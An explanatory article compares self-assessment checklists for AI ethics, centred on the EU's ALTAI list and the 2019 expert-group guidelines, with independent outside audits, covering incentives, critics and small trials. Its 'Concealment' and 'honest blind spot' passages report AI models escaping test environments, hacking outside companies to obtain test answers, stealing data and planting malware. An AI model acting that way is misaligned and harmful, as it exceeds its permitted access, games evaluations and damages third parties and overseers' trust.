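# Self-assessment checklists in AI ethics and the case for outside audit

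## What self-assessment and outside audit are, and why it matters who checks

In AI ethics, self-assessment is a check of an AI system by the organisation that builds or uses it. It is usually a questionnaire, with questions such as whether the training data covers the people the system will be used to judge, whether a human can overrule it, and who is responsible for its mistakes. A prominent example is the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the European Union's expert group on AI published in July 2020 to accompany its 2019 ethics guidelines. Many other frameworks also use questionnaires.

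Critics complain that self-assessment checklists let developers assess their own work, and they usually propose an outside audit as the remedy, in which an independent body does the checking. According to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

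### Four kinds of check

A restaurant chain offers an example of each kind. A cook who writes down the fridge temperature every morning is doing a self-assessment. When head office sends its own food-safety officer to review the cook's log, that is an internal audit, a structured check by staff of the same organisation who did not do the work (in the case of AI, who did not build the system). If the chain hires a hygiene firm to test its kitchens against a published standard, that is a third-party audit, or outside audit, a check against stated criteria by a body independent of the organisation. A visit from the council's food inspector is an inspection. The inspector works for a public authority with legal powers and can arrive unannounced and without the chain's consent.

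In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "assessment" for any activity that measures a system or confirms a claim about it. They reserve "audit" for a systematic examination of evidence by a qualified party, which gives assurance that information is accurate or that an organisation meets a standard. By these definitions, a design team that fills in a checklist about its own product has done an assessment, but hardly an audit.

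*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) includes independence in its definition of an audit, but also describes internal audits that outsiders do not regard as independent. It says outsiders distrust these audits because organisations run them in very different ways and rarely share the results. Internal audits can still help a company, for example by improving a product before release or catching a breach of the rules before it damages the company's reputation. But Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to reassure outsiders, even when the audit team has some distance from the product team.

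### The homework phrase

To "mark your own homework" is a British expression for judging your own work, and it implies that the mark will be generous. A judge used it at the end of a public inquiry into the British press, which the government had set up after journalists hacked a murdered teenager's phone. The newspapers had offered to replace their failed complaints body with a new one, built on contracts between publishers. Leveson (2012), in *Lord Justice Leveson's statement on the publication of his report*, rejected the offer because editors would sit on the main board: "It is still the industry marking its own homework." His alternative still let the press organise its own regulator, but with an independent chair and no serving editors. Newspapers would join for the benefits of membership, and legislation would only set up a process for recognising the new body.

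Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, applied the phrase to AI eleven years later. In the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he said that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, that even they did not always understand what their models might become capable of, and that they had some incentive to race one another. He argued that it was therefore unwise to rely on them "marking their own homework". He said the government would build its own testing institute and not "rush to regulate". A week later, governments and AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release, according to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*.

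Researchers use the phrase too, often in the American form. Brundage and colleagues write that reliance on companies "grading their own homework" has "a checkered track record in many industries". Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they also have a stake in the matter.

The metaphor of grading your own homework may be a little unfair to students. The Teaching Professor's *Self-Graded Homework* raises the worries that students who grade themselves have a reason to be generous and may not know enough to grade accurately. But the study it describes concluded that students can and do grade themselves honestly. That result is weak evidence about a company with a product to sell, but it is a reason to look at what self-assessment does in practice before condemning it.

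### Who checks, and whether anyone can compel the check

Leveson and Sunak both objected to the choice of checker, but neither forced anyone to accept a better one. Who does the checking is a separate question from whether the organisation may refuse the check. The checker can be the organisation itself or an outsider, and the check can be voluntary or compulsory, which gives four combinations.

| | Voluntary | Binding |
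|---|---|---|
| The organisation checks itself | ALTAI and similar codes and checklists; safety testing that leading AI companies have pledged to do themselves | Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms; internal control under the EU AI Act |
| An outsider checks | Testing by governments or outside evaluators with an AI company's agreement | New York City's bias audits of hiring software; yearly audits of large online platforms in the EU; audits under bills now before the US Congress |

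"Internal control" is a term from EU product law. Before selling certain products, a company must show that they meet the legal requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. Under internal control, the company does this assessment itself, without any outside body. For some AI systems, the Act instead involves a notified body, a private organisation that an EU state has designated for the task, so the Act also belongs partly in the bottom right-hand cell.

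Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, have so far relied mostly on voluntary checks. A bill described in the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Some supporters of such bills do not want every check to be mandatory. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, accepts a voluntary market for verification when the concern is unreliable business software or chatbots that might harm teenagers, and reserves mandatory checks for catastrophic risks.

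We can infer little about how thorough a check is from whether it is mandatory. A law can require a company only to fill in its own form, while another company may let outsiders in voluntarily.

### Concealment

Brundage and colleagues attribute the weakness of developers' own evaluations to misaligned incentives and limited understanding. A developer with bad incentives may know about a fault and keep quiet. The following invented figures illustrate that choice.

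Suppose a developer knows of a fault that would cost C to fix. If it says nothing, there is a probability p that someone discovers the silence, and the developer then loses L in fines, compensation and customers. Counting only money, the developer gains by fixing the fault when

C < p × L

Suppose C is 200,000 euros and L is 2 million euros. If p is 5%, the expected loss from silence is 100,000 euros, so silence is cheaper than fixing the fault by 100,000 euros. If p is 20%, the expected loss rises to 400,000 euros, and fixing the fault is cheaper by 200,000 euros. The two options cost the same when p is 10%.

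Two policies could change this developer's decision. A heavier penalty raises L, but at a 5% chance of discovery, L would have to exceed 4 million euros before the repair paid for itself. An outside check raises p. A teacher can do the same with self-marked homework by re-marking a random half of the assignments and docking points from students who graded themselves too generously. Compulsory self-assessment has a less certain effect. It may raise L if the law punishes signed false answers, but it hardly changes p if nobody reads the form.

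The formula leaves out conscience and professional pride, both of which favour the repair. It also leaves out other people's losses, because L is the developer's own loss. If a fault does 10 million euros of damage to strangers, L includes only the part that someone makes the developer pay.

Nobody knows p for real AI systems, and Freedman and Hadfield (2026) build their case on this in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by its own models. Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public learned of these events only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. The piece advocates for one of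 the audit bills, and the OpenAI case only partly supports its argument, since Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. Still, relying on the victim to be a technology company with a security team is a poor way to detect such events.

### The honest blind spot

The Anthropic case illustrates a different failure. According to Freedman and Hadfield, a contractor accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies. In one case they stole data, and in another they planted malware. Anthropic found out only months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its records, so it could not have been concealing the break-ins before then.

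Penalties do not solve this problem, because a developer can weigh C against p × L only for a fault it knows about. A large enough fine might persuade it to search harder, but the same people would search with the same assumptions about where faults are likely to be. Brundage and colleagues point to groupthink, the habit in close teams of keeping doubts to oneself and explaining warnings away. They also cite testing by British and American government institutes that found safety problems before release, which the developers then fixed. This is evidence that outside testing can help a willing developer.

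The line between concealment and honest error is also blurry. People with a stake in an answer tend to notice and remember the evidence for it, largely without realizing they are doing so. So a developer can answer every checklist question sincerely and still err in their own favor.

Outside auditors have blind spots too. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that frontier systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor with an outdated test will miss a fault in good faith, as the developer did.

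### The auditor who may lose a client

In many audit markets, the organisation under audit chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement called "auditee pays". The auditor then has a financial incentive to overlook problems, much as the developer does, because reporting them could lose it a client, while the developer would have to pay to fix them.

In another invented case, an auditor finds a serious fault. The client is worth 150,000 euros a year and would otherwise stay for five more years, a total of 750,000 euros. If reporting the fault raises the chance that the client leaves by 40 percentage points, it costs the auditor 300,000 euros on average. Hiding the fault would cost the auditor 2 million euros if it were exposed. With a 5% chance of exposure, that is 100,000 euros on average, so the auditor makes more money by hiding the fault. With a 20% chance, it is 400,000 euros, and the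 auditor does better to report it. Hiring an outsider therefore doesn't remove the incentive problem, and somebody still has to check the auditor.

Independence here means that the checker is free from financial, personal and contractual pressure by the organisation it checks. Brundage and colleagues agree that an auditor's fee must not depend on the result, but they consider this rule too weak, because the auditor may still believe that future work, or continued access to the system, depends on a favourable finding. Researchers have tested this concern in experiments on auditor pay in other industries. Some professions also treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay under such a limit, because there are so few companies to audit.

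An evaluator's independence depends on more than who pays it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define evaluation as independent when evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue their work over time. An evaluator that borrows its computing power, or tests a model through an account the developer can close, is less independent than its contract suggests. Even an evaluator that takes no money from any AI company could still face objections to its political allegiances. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk.

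A weak audit may be worse than none if people believe it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Critics call this "audit washing", which means using a weak or narrow audit to look as if someone has checked. An older, related term is "ethics washing", which means using ethics statements or processes to look responsible, or to delay regulation, without changing conduct.

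### What self-assessment offers

Self-assessment has several advantages over an outside audit. The developer's staff know where the data came from and which shortcuts they took, whereas Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models had only an ordinary user's access. Self-assessment is also quick, since a team can repeat it after every change without negotiating a contract or handing over trade secrets. It is cheaper too. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that even the lightest audit they propose for a frontier developer would cost 300,000 to 600,000 dollars. A small firm with a hiring tool would need a far smaller audit, but a questionnaire would cost it little beyond staff time. A team can also use a checklist while the system is still being designed and a dataset is easy to replace. Outside auditors can come in before release too,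 but Verma and colleagues warn that when they come afterwards, repairs may take a long time and the harm can spread in the meantime.

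## The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and their checklist

In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, wanted advice on building a competitive and ethical AI industry in Europe. It selected 52 people from civil society, universities and industry, and in June it formed them into the High-Level Expert Group on AI, according to *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the website of the group's finished checklist. The group's job was to write ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments.

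Half of the members came from business. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, counts 23 from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM, or 26 including lobby associations, compared with ten consumer and civil rights organisations and only four experts in ethics. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) gives a total of 56, with 26 from business, 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies. The higher total may include people who joined late, since the European Trade Union Confederation got in only when one of its member unions gave up a seat. A Commission spokesperson defended the group as broad in expertise and geography, and said it had few ethicists because it did not work only on ethics.

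EUobserver found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding links to large technology companies. The philosopher Luciano Floridi ran an Oxford lab with money from Google and Microsoft, and Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both said the money had not influenced their work. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Toronto worried less about bribery than about self-selection. His concern was that academics who are critical of the companies are less likely to apply for their money, so friendlier views become over-represented. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

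### From guidelines to checklist

The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group called an AI system trustworthy if it was lawful, ethical and robust. Robust here means the system works reliably and does not cause accidental harm.

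The ethical part starts from four principles, which *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) lists as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how and why a system reaches its decisions). The group derived seven requirements from these principles. In order, they concern human control over the system, its reliability and safety, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. In the last chapter of the guidelines, the group turned the requirements into questions for developers, which formed the first version of the assessment list.

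Both the guidelines and the checklist were voluntary. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) states that the guidelines are not legally binding and are no substitute for regulation. According to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, neither the guidelines nor the list creates legal rights or imposes legal obligations towards third parties. A rejected job applicant therefore could not sue a company for ignoring the list, but could still sue under discrimination law.

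The Commission piloted the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019 with more than 350 stakeholders. Participants could fill in an online survey or post their experiences on a Commission forum, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI also held fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies. The comments pointed to possible improvements in the list's feasibility, content, structure, and relation to existing rules and best practices. The group responded by shortening the list, removing overlapping questions, letting users skip questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant, and cutting adjectives that readers could interpret differently. It also separated legal duties from recommendations, but it reported no changes concerning who should check the answers.

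The revised list, ALTAI, came out on 17 July 2020 as a document and a web tool. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020) describes it as a checklist that guides AI developers and users in putting the principles into practice.

### A hiring tool goes through the list

In *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that a mixed team answer the questions. It suggests including designers, data scientists, purchasing staff, people who will work with the system, lawyers and managers, and it allows outsiders to join. Before answering the questions, the team should assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The organisation does this assessment itself, as it does the checklist.

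Suppose a small software firm builds a tool that reads job applications and picks a shortlist. It trains the tool on one client's past hiring decisions, then tries it on 1,000 old applications, 600 from men and 400 from women. The tool shortlists 120 of the men (20%) and 48 of the women (12%). Interviewers find 90 of the shortlisted men and 36 of the shortlisted women suitable, which is 75% of each shortlisted group.

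The firm has decided that its tool is fair if shortlisted men and women are equally likely to be suitable. Its team now truthfully answers the checklist's questions on the fifth requirement, which covers diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.

| Question in ALTAI, shortened | The firm's answer | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Did you consider whether the data represent the people affected? | Yes. 40% of the applications came from women. | The client's past decisions may have favoured men, and the tool learned from them. |
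| Did you test for specific target groups? | Yes, for men and women. | The firm ran no test for age or disability, because the client had no records of either. |
| Did you consider other definitions of fairness? | Yes, in one meeting. | Nobody worked out the results under another definition. |
| Did you measure the definition you chose? | Yes. The figure is 75% for both groups. | A woman's chance of reaching the shortlist was 40% lower than a man's. |
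| Did you consult the affected communities about the definition? | No. | The firm does not have to give a reason or do anything about it. |

The firm has truthfully answered yes to four of the five questions. But it cannot know whether its tool is unfair to women, because that depends on how many suitable women the tool rejected, and nobody interviewed the women it rejected. A careful expert would notice this gap, and a thorough team might find it through ALTAI's question about whether the firm assessed if the system's outcomes might disproportionately affect some groups. But the firm could also answer yes to that question just for having compared men with women, and the list doesn't specify how large a difference between them is too large. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports the same two criticisms of ALTAI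 in general, that it has no criterion for judging the answers and that it leaves the judging to the business.

The firm does not have to attach any evidence either. It can keep the test results, the meeting minutes and the answers themselves private. No regulator receives a copy, and the client and the applicants see one only if the firm chooses to share it.

The firm could even have removed the awkward question about consultation. The group intended ALTAI for "flexible use", so organisations may take the parts that seem relevant and add others. This flexibility is reasonable, because a question about addiction makes sense for a video app but very little for a machine that sorts parcels. But it also lets the person who would have to answer a question decide whether it is relevant. In a disclaimer at the front, the group's members say that they "do not offer any guarantee" that a system assessed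 with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

Still, completing the checklist may help the firm. Another question under the same requirement is whether people can report bias or poor performance. A team that had never thought of this could add a contact address to the rejection email the same afternoon. A good question may be all a developer needs to correct an honest oversight, though a private form does little to prevent concealment. The next section covers trials of ALTAI on real projects.

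### What the group wrote about outside audits

The seventh requirement, accountability, includes a passage on auditability, meaning how far a system's algorithms, data and design can be assessed. Both critics and defenders of the guidelines can find support in this passage. For applications that affect fundamental rights, including safety-critical ones, the group wrote that "AI systems should be able to be independently audited". ALTAI repeats this sentence from the 2019 guidelines. The group also wrote that evaluations by internal and external auditors, and access to records of them, "can contribute" to trustworthy AI, but that auditability does not necessarily require a company to disclose its business model or intellectual property.

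A defender can point out that the group accepted the case for outside audit in 2019 and applied it to the kinds of system that most worry people. The hiring firm's tool would presumably be one of them, since discrimination is a matter of fundamental rights. A critic can reply that a system can be "able to be audited" without ever being audited. The sentence does not require anyone to carry out an audit, sets no date or standard for one, and does not specify who would choose or pay the auditor.

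ALTAI turns the passage into questions for the developer. One is whether the firm ensured that independent third parties could audit the system. The hiring firm can answer yes if it has kept good records, even if no auditor reads them. Another is whether it planned for any "external guidance or third-party auditing processes", which a conversation with a consultant might satisfy. ALTAI's glossary defines an audit as an independent examination, and the group never presented the list as an audit.

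Floridi told EUobserver in late 2020 that principles had turned into requirements and then into standards, and that next "someone takes that as a business". He said he was talking to major companies that hoped to make a lot of money from auditing AI once regulation arrived.

### Metzinger and the red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, wrote the best-known attack on the guidelines. It was published in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as the guidelines appeared. In the extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and the phrase "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense, because only people can be trustworthy. He argues that reliable AI would help an untrustworthy government behave badly more effectively.

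Metzinger's main charge was ethics washing. According to Klöver and Fanta, he argued that companies prolong the debate about ethics to delay legislation. He thought politicians did this too. In a further passage, which Haggstrom (2019) quotes with approval in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Metzinger accuses industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time". Haggstrom is not neutral, as he had worked with Metzinger on text that was left out of the final version.

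Metzinger's chief example was the fate of the "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. The group had asked him to draft them with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. After several workshops, their list included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide the fact that they are AI. According to EUobserver, the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then told Metzinger to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger says that industry representatives threatened to leave the group if the word stayed in. The final text uses "critical concerns" instead.

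Most of this account comes from Metzinger, but he has some support. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also sat on the group. She told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association DigitalEurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this in 2019. She later described the group as very diverse and said she strongly believed in that diversity.

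The quarrel was not simply between ethicists and industry. Bergmann, who came from a company, helped draft the red lines. When Metzinger and others wrote a section on long-term risks, such as systems so intelligent that they escape human control, the strongest opposition came from two academics, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum. Klöver and Fanta report that both threatened to withdraw if the section stayed in. Only a footnote survived, which says that many members considered such risks unrealistic.

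Because the red lines were dropped, no answer on the ALTAI checklist rules a system out. Many of its questions are about reducing a risk, informing users or recording a trade-off. A firm whose product scores citizens could work through the whole list and finish with a set of improvements to the product instead of a reason not to build it.

Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise of which he was not proud, but also "the best in the world on the subject", and he considered their basis in European fundamental rights excellent. Klöver and Fanta, whose article is hostile to the process, found the text "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier codes. The Commission reports in the EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2019)168* (2019) that stakeholders on the whole welcomed the practical nature of the guidelines. This is modest praise, since the guidelines imposed no obligations for stakeholders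 to object to.

### Principles without enforcement

Other critics doubted that any set of principles could work without someone to enforce it. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, argued this in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). AI ethics had borrowed its style from medicine, where a few broad principles guide doctors. But Mittelstadt argued that software developers have nothing comparable to what supports those principles in medicine. Doctors share an aim, the health of the patient, and owe the patient a legal duty of care. They also have a long professional tradition, tested ways of turning principles into decisions, and licensing bodies that can end a career.

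Thilo Hagendorff, a German ethicist, compared 22 sets of guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) and objected that breaking them had no consequences. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions, had gathered more than 160 sets of AI guidelines by 2020 and found practical enforcement mechanisms in only about ten.

Critics also complained that ethics might crowd out rights people already had. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, Wagner examined an earlier EU advisory body's principles, which the Commission planned to build on. They included human dignity, which is a fundamental right, alongside sustainability, which is not, and they left out freedom of assembly. Wagner thought this blurred both ethics and rights. A new list of principles can leave out a right without anyone voting to abolish it. Molavi (2019), in a paper on the Commission's own forum, warned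 of "ethics shopping", or picking whichever code suits you. Molavi proposed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an existing framework and wanted law enforcement to be the next step.

ALTAI partly addresses Wagner's criticism, because the rights assessment that should come before the checklist includes questions about discrimination, children, personal data, freedom of expression and freedom of assembly, and refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also comes closer to the tested methods that Mittelstadt found missing, since a question about who can report bias is far more usable than the word "fairness", but it did not fix the lack of consequences.

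### The replies

The simplest defence is that the group designed the list for learning. In the introduction to ALTAI, it writes of encouraging "thoughtful reflection" and raising awareness. It had already warned in the 2018 draft that trustworthy AI was "not about ticking boxes" and that no code of ethics could replace ethical reasoning. If the list was meant for learning, it is somewhat unfair to criticise it for lacking inspectors, because enforcement was not its purpose.

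This defence would be stronger if the Commission had kept to it. On its page about ALTAI, the Commission wrote that the list would "help to ensure that users benefit from AI without being exposed to unnecessary risks". That promises protection to people who will never see the answers. ALTAI looks sensible as a teaching aid, but the critics are right that the protection it gives a job applicant depends entirely on the firm's goodwill and competence.

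Another argument for the guidelines is that the group wrote them in less than a year, while the EU's binding law on AI, the AI Act, was not in place until 2024. In 2019, a company that wanted Europe-wide advice specific to AI had no statute to consult. Metzinger would reply that the ethics work helped delay the law, and there is some evidence for a short delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time, and that it had not resumed the discussion when the guidelines came out. Pachl later told EUobserver that the group's recommendations on regulation ended up "rather watered-down".

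But if industry hoped that ethics guidelines would prevent a law, that hope failed fairly quickly. In February 2020, ten months after the guidelines, the Commission published a White Paper that proposed compulsory conformity assessments for high-risk AI before sale. It proposed the AI Act itself in April 2021. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and another member of the group, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, welcomed the assessments as the White Paper's strongest idea. They objected that the plan covered only high-risk sectors, so anything without that label could escape assessment. Nobody knows how soon a law would have come without the guidelines, but two years from guidelines to a bill is short for EU legislation.

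The last defence is that the guidelines shaped the law. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* calls them the backbone of the Act's approach to trustworthiness, and cites three of its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front of an EU law that explain its purpose. According to Recital 7, the rules should take the guidelines into account. Recital 27 describes the seven requirements and invites people to apply them. Recital 165 encourages companies to adopt further requirements voluntarily, with the guidelines as one source of ideas.

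Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own, and these three leave the ethical requirements largely voluntary. The binding part took less from the guidelines. EUobserver reports that the 2021 proposal used only five of the seven requirements, and that the Commission explained in a footnote that environmental and social well-being were "too vague for a legal act". Metzinger and Coeckelbergh, two of the experts, complained that the Commission had written the White Paper without direct input from the group, whose members had to read about it in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

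Some of the red lines returned in the Act. It bans certain kinds of social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. It does not cover military systems, including autonomous weapons. Metzinger had asked for rules that were "binding, enforceable and democratically fully legitimised", and on the points the Act does cover, legislators gave him at least part of what the expert group had not.

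The checklist, known as ALTAI, remained in use after the debate about it subsided. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) applied it to a driver-assistance system at a fictional company and found it largely usable, but called for separate versions for different stages of development. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (October 2026), a training framework, still sorts its technical and organisational measures under ALTAI's requirements.

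## Tests of whether codes and checklists change what people do

A researcher could test whether a checklist changes conduct by giving it to some development teams and not others, then having an outsider compare the systems the teams built. In the more modest trials of ALTAI, researchers took the list to a project team that was willing to use it and reported how it went.

### ALTAI on three projects

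Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, worked through the list for SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes a car when its radar and camera detect a pedestrian ahead. They invented a parts supplier, Company X, as its manufacturer. Two students drafted the answers, two researchers revised them with a focus on ethics, and four engineers from industry reviewed the result.

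They judged every question about safety, security, accuracy and privacy to be relevant. They set aside the questions about telling users they are dealing with a machine, users growing attached to it, and access for disabled people, because the braking system does not interact with the driver and the carmaker designs the dashboard. They also dropped the question about redress, since the driver remains responsible, and all of the sixth requirement, on society and the environment. These are sensible answers for a parts supplier, but the carmaker answers the questions left to it only if it fills in a list too, and ALTAI is voluntary for both.

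Under the plans that the exercise produced, SMIRK would signal when conditions were outside those it was designed for, so that the carmaker could warn the driver with a dashboard light. Later versions would need a way for drivers to report braking for no reason, such as a button, so that the system could learn from its false alarms. Company X would hire outside auditors, but for a car-industry safety certificate. It had no ethics board, and when the list asked about one, it answered that it closely followed discussions in the industry. Borg and colleagues concluded that appropriate safety and security certification would be sufficient for ALTAI, so on the technical questions the list added little to existing car-industry standards. The trial's main weakness is that the company is fictional. The trial also did not measure whether the plans made the prototype safer.

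Stahl and Leach (2023), in *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research*, applied an assessment closely based on ALTAI to the Human Brain Project, a large European project that was building computing infrastructure for neuroscience. They examined how far it helped people identify and reduce ethical, social and technical problems. They concluded that assessments made in advance have the potential to help, but work best alongside other tools and legislation, because many problems arise from how a system interacts with the people and organisations around it, which a research team can only partly foresee. This conclusion falls short of showing a measured change in what the researchers did.

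A more recent trial is consistent with these findings. In *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy*, Saad, Dias and colleagues (2026) used ALTAI in AI-PROGNOSIS, an EU-funded project developing models to help diagnose and treat Parkinson's disease. They asked ten of the project's developers and data scientists to rate the importance of each part of the list from 1 (low) to 3 (high), or to mark it as unrelated to the project. Accuracy averaged about 2.5, while effects on society and democracy averaged 1.4. Environmental effects received no score because the developers considered them unrelated.

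The survey covered only ten people from one project and measured their opinions, not their conduct. Saad and colleagues say that it does not validate ALTAI. Still, the developers put social and environmental effects last, and the SMIRK team had left them out. Developers are most likely to skip questions about these effects when they choose which parts of ALTAI to answer.

### A code of ethics and 168 developers

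None of these trials had a comparison group. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) used one in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, but they tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, rather than a checklist. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer.

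The researchers told about half of the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code. These participants saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The researchers told the others only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read eleven short stories about dilemmas at work, mostly adapted from posts on a developers' forum, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

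The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any of the eleven stories. One story resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's software kept a diesel car's pollution within the limits only when it detected an official test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who had the code (43%) were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not have it (38%).

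Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it afterwards would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of infamous cases might work better than a code. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways.

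The experiment has several weaknesses. It measured what people said they would do, which is probably more ethical than what they would do under pressure from a manager. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to that message. The groups were also small. By a rough calculation, with about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a true difference only if it was larger than 25 percentage points. In a story about collecting user data, 28% of students with the code chose the first option, compared with 44% of those without it. In groups of about 30, chance could easily produce that gap, but the experiment could also miss a real effect of that size.

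Earlier research on codes in other fields was mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. A checklist also demands more than a code, since someone has to write down an answer about their own system. It is fair to conclude that giving developers a code does not have a large effect on their stated choices, and that anyone who expects more from a checklist needs separate evidence.

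### What practitioners want from a checklist

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked with 48 people from 12 technology companies who might have to use a fairness checklist, including product managers, data scientists, engineers and designers. After 14 interviews, they held 27 workshops in which participants marked the items of a draft checklist as easy or difficult, suggested changes and discussed how their companies might use it.

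Participants said that a few enthusiasts did the fairness work, when they happened to notice a problem. One described being "this annoying squeaky wheel", and another said, "I get paid to go fast." Junior staff worried that raising concerns would hurt their careers. Many participants hoped that a checklist would make raising concerns a normal part of the job. They had seen this happen with accessibility, the design of products that disabled people can use. One participant said that teams used to release products despite accessibility problems, but would delay releases to fix them after the company introduced formal checks.

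Participants also worried about box-ticking. One remembered colleagues who had completed a security checklist and thought "I'm good!" when they were not. Another warned that an item requiring a set number of anything would be "easy to game, without making things more fair". The finished checklist therefore has no pass marks. Teams using it are supposed to "scrutinize" their plans for possible harms and define their own criteria for fairness.

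This objection is the opposite of the one made against ALTAI, which is that it has no standard for judging the answers. Both are reasonable, because a team can aim at a numerical threshold and ignore everything else, but without a threshold almost any answer can pass. The problem is worst when the team is the only judge of its answers. A competent reader from outside the team could reject a poor answer to an open question without needing a number.

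Some participants wanted such a reader, at least inside the company. One product manager imagined a vice-president reading a quarterly report that marked each team's fairness work green, yellow or red, and asking why a team was red. Others wanted worked examples, items that fitted the stages of their existing work, and freedom to adapt the list. They expected the most difficulty in consulting the people a system affects and in monitoring fairness after release.

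Madaio and colleagues learned what practitioners believe would work, but did not test whether the checklist changed any product. They recruited mainly through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, which probably attracted people who already cared about fairness. The enthusiasm for checklists may therefore be unrepresentative, but the fear of box-ticking is stronger evidence when it comes from people who wanted the list to succeed. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, a follow-up by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, looks at how practitioners adapt such a list, since general lists can be too vague to use. Borg and colleagues had asked for industry-specific versions of ALTAI for much the same reason.

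### The surgical checklist

Medicine has much better data. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidelines for safe surgery, which became the basis of a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items are concrete. For example, the team checks whether the patient has received antibiotics within the past hour and whether the nurse has counted the sponges.

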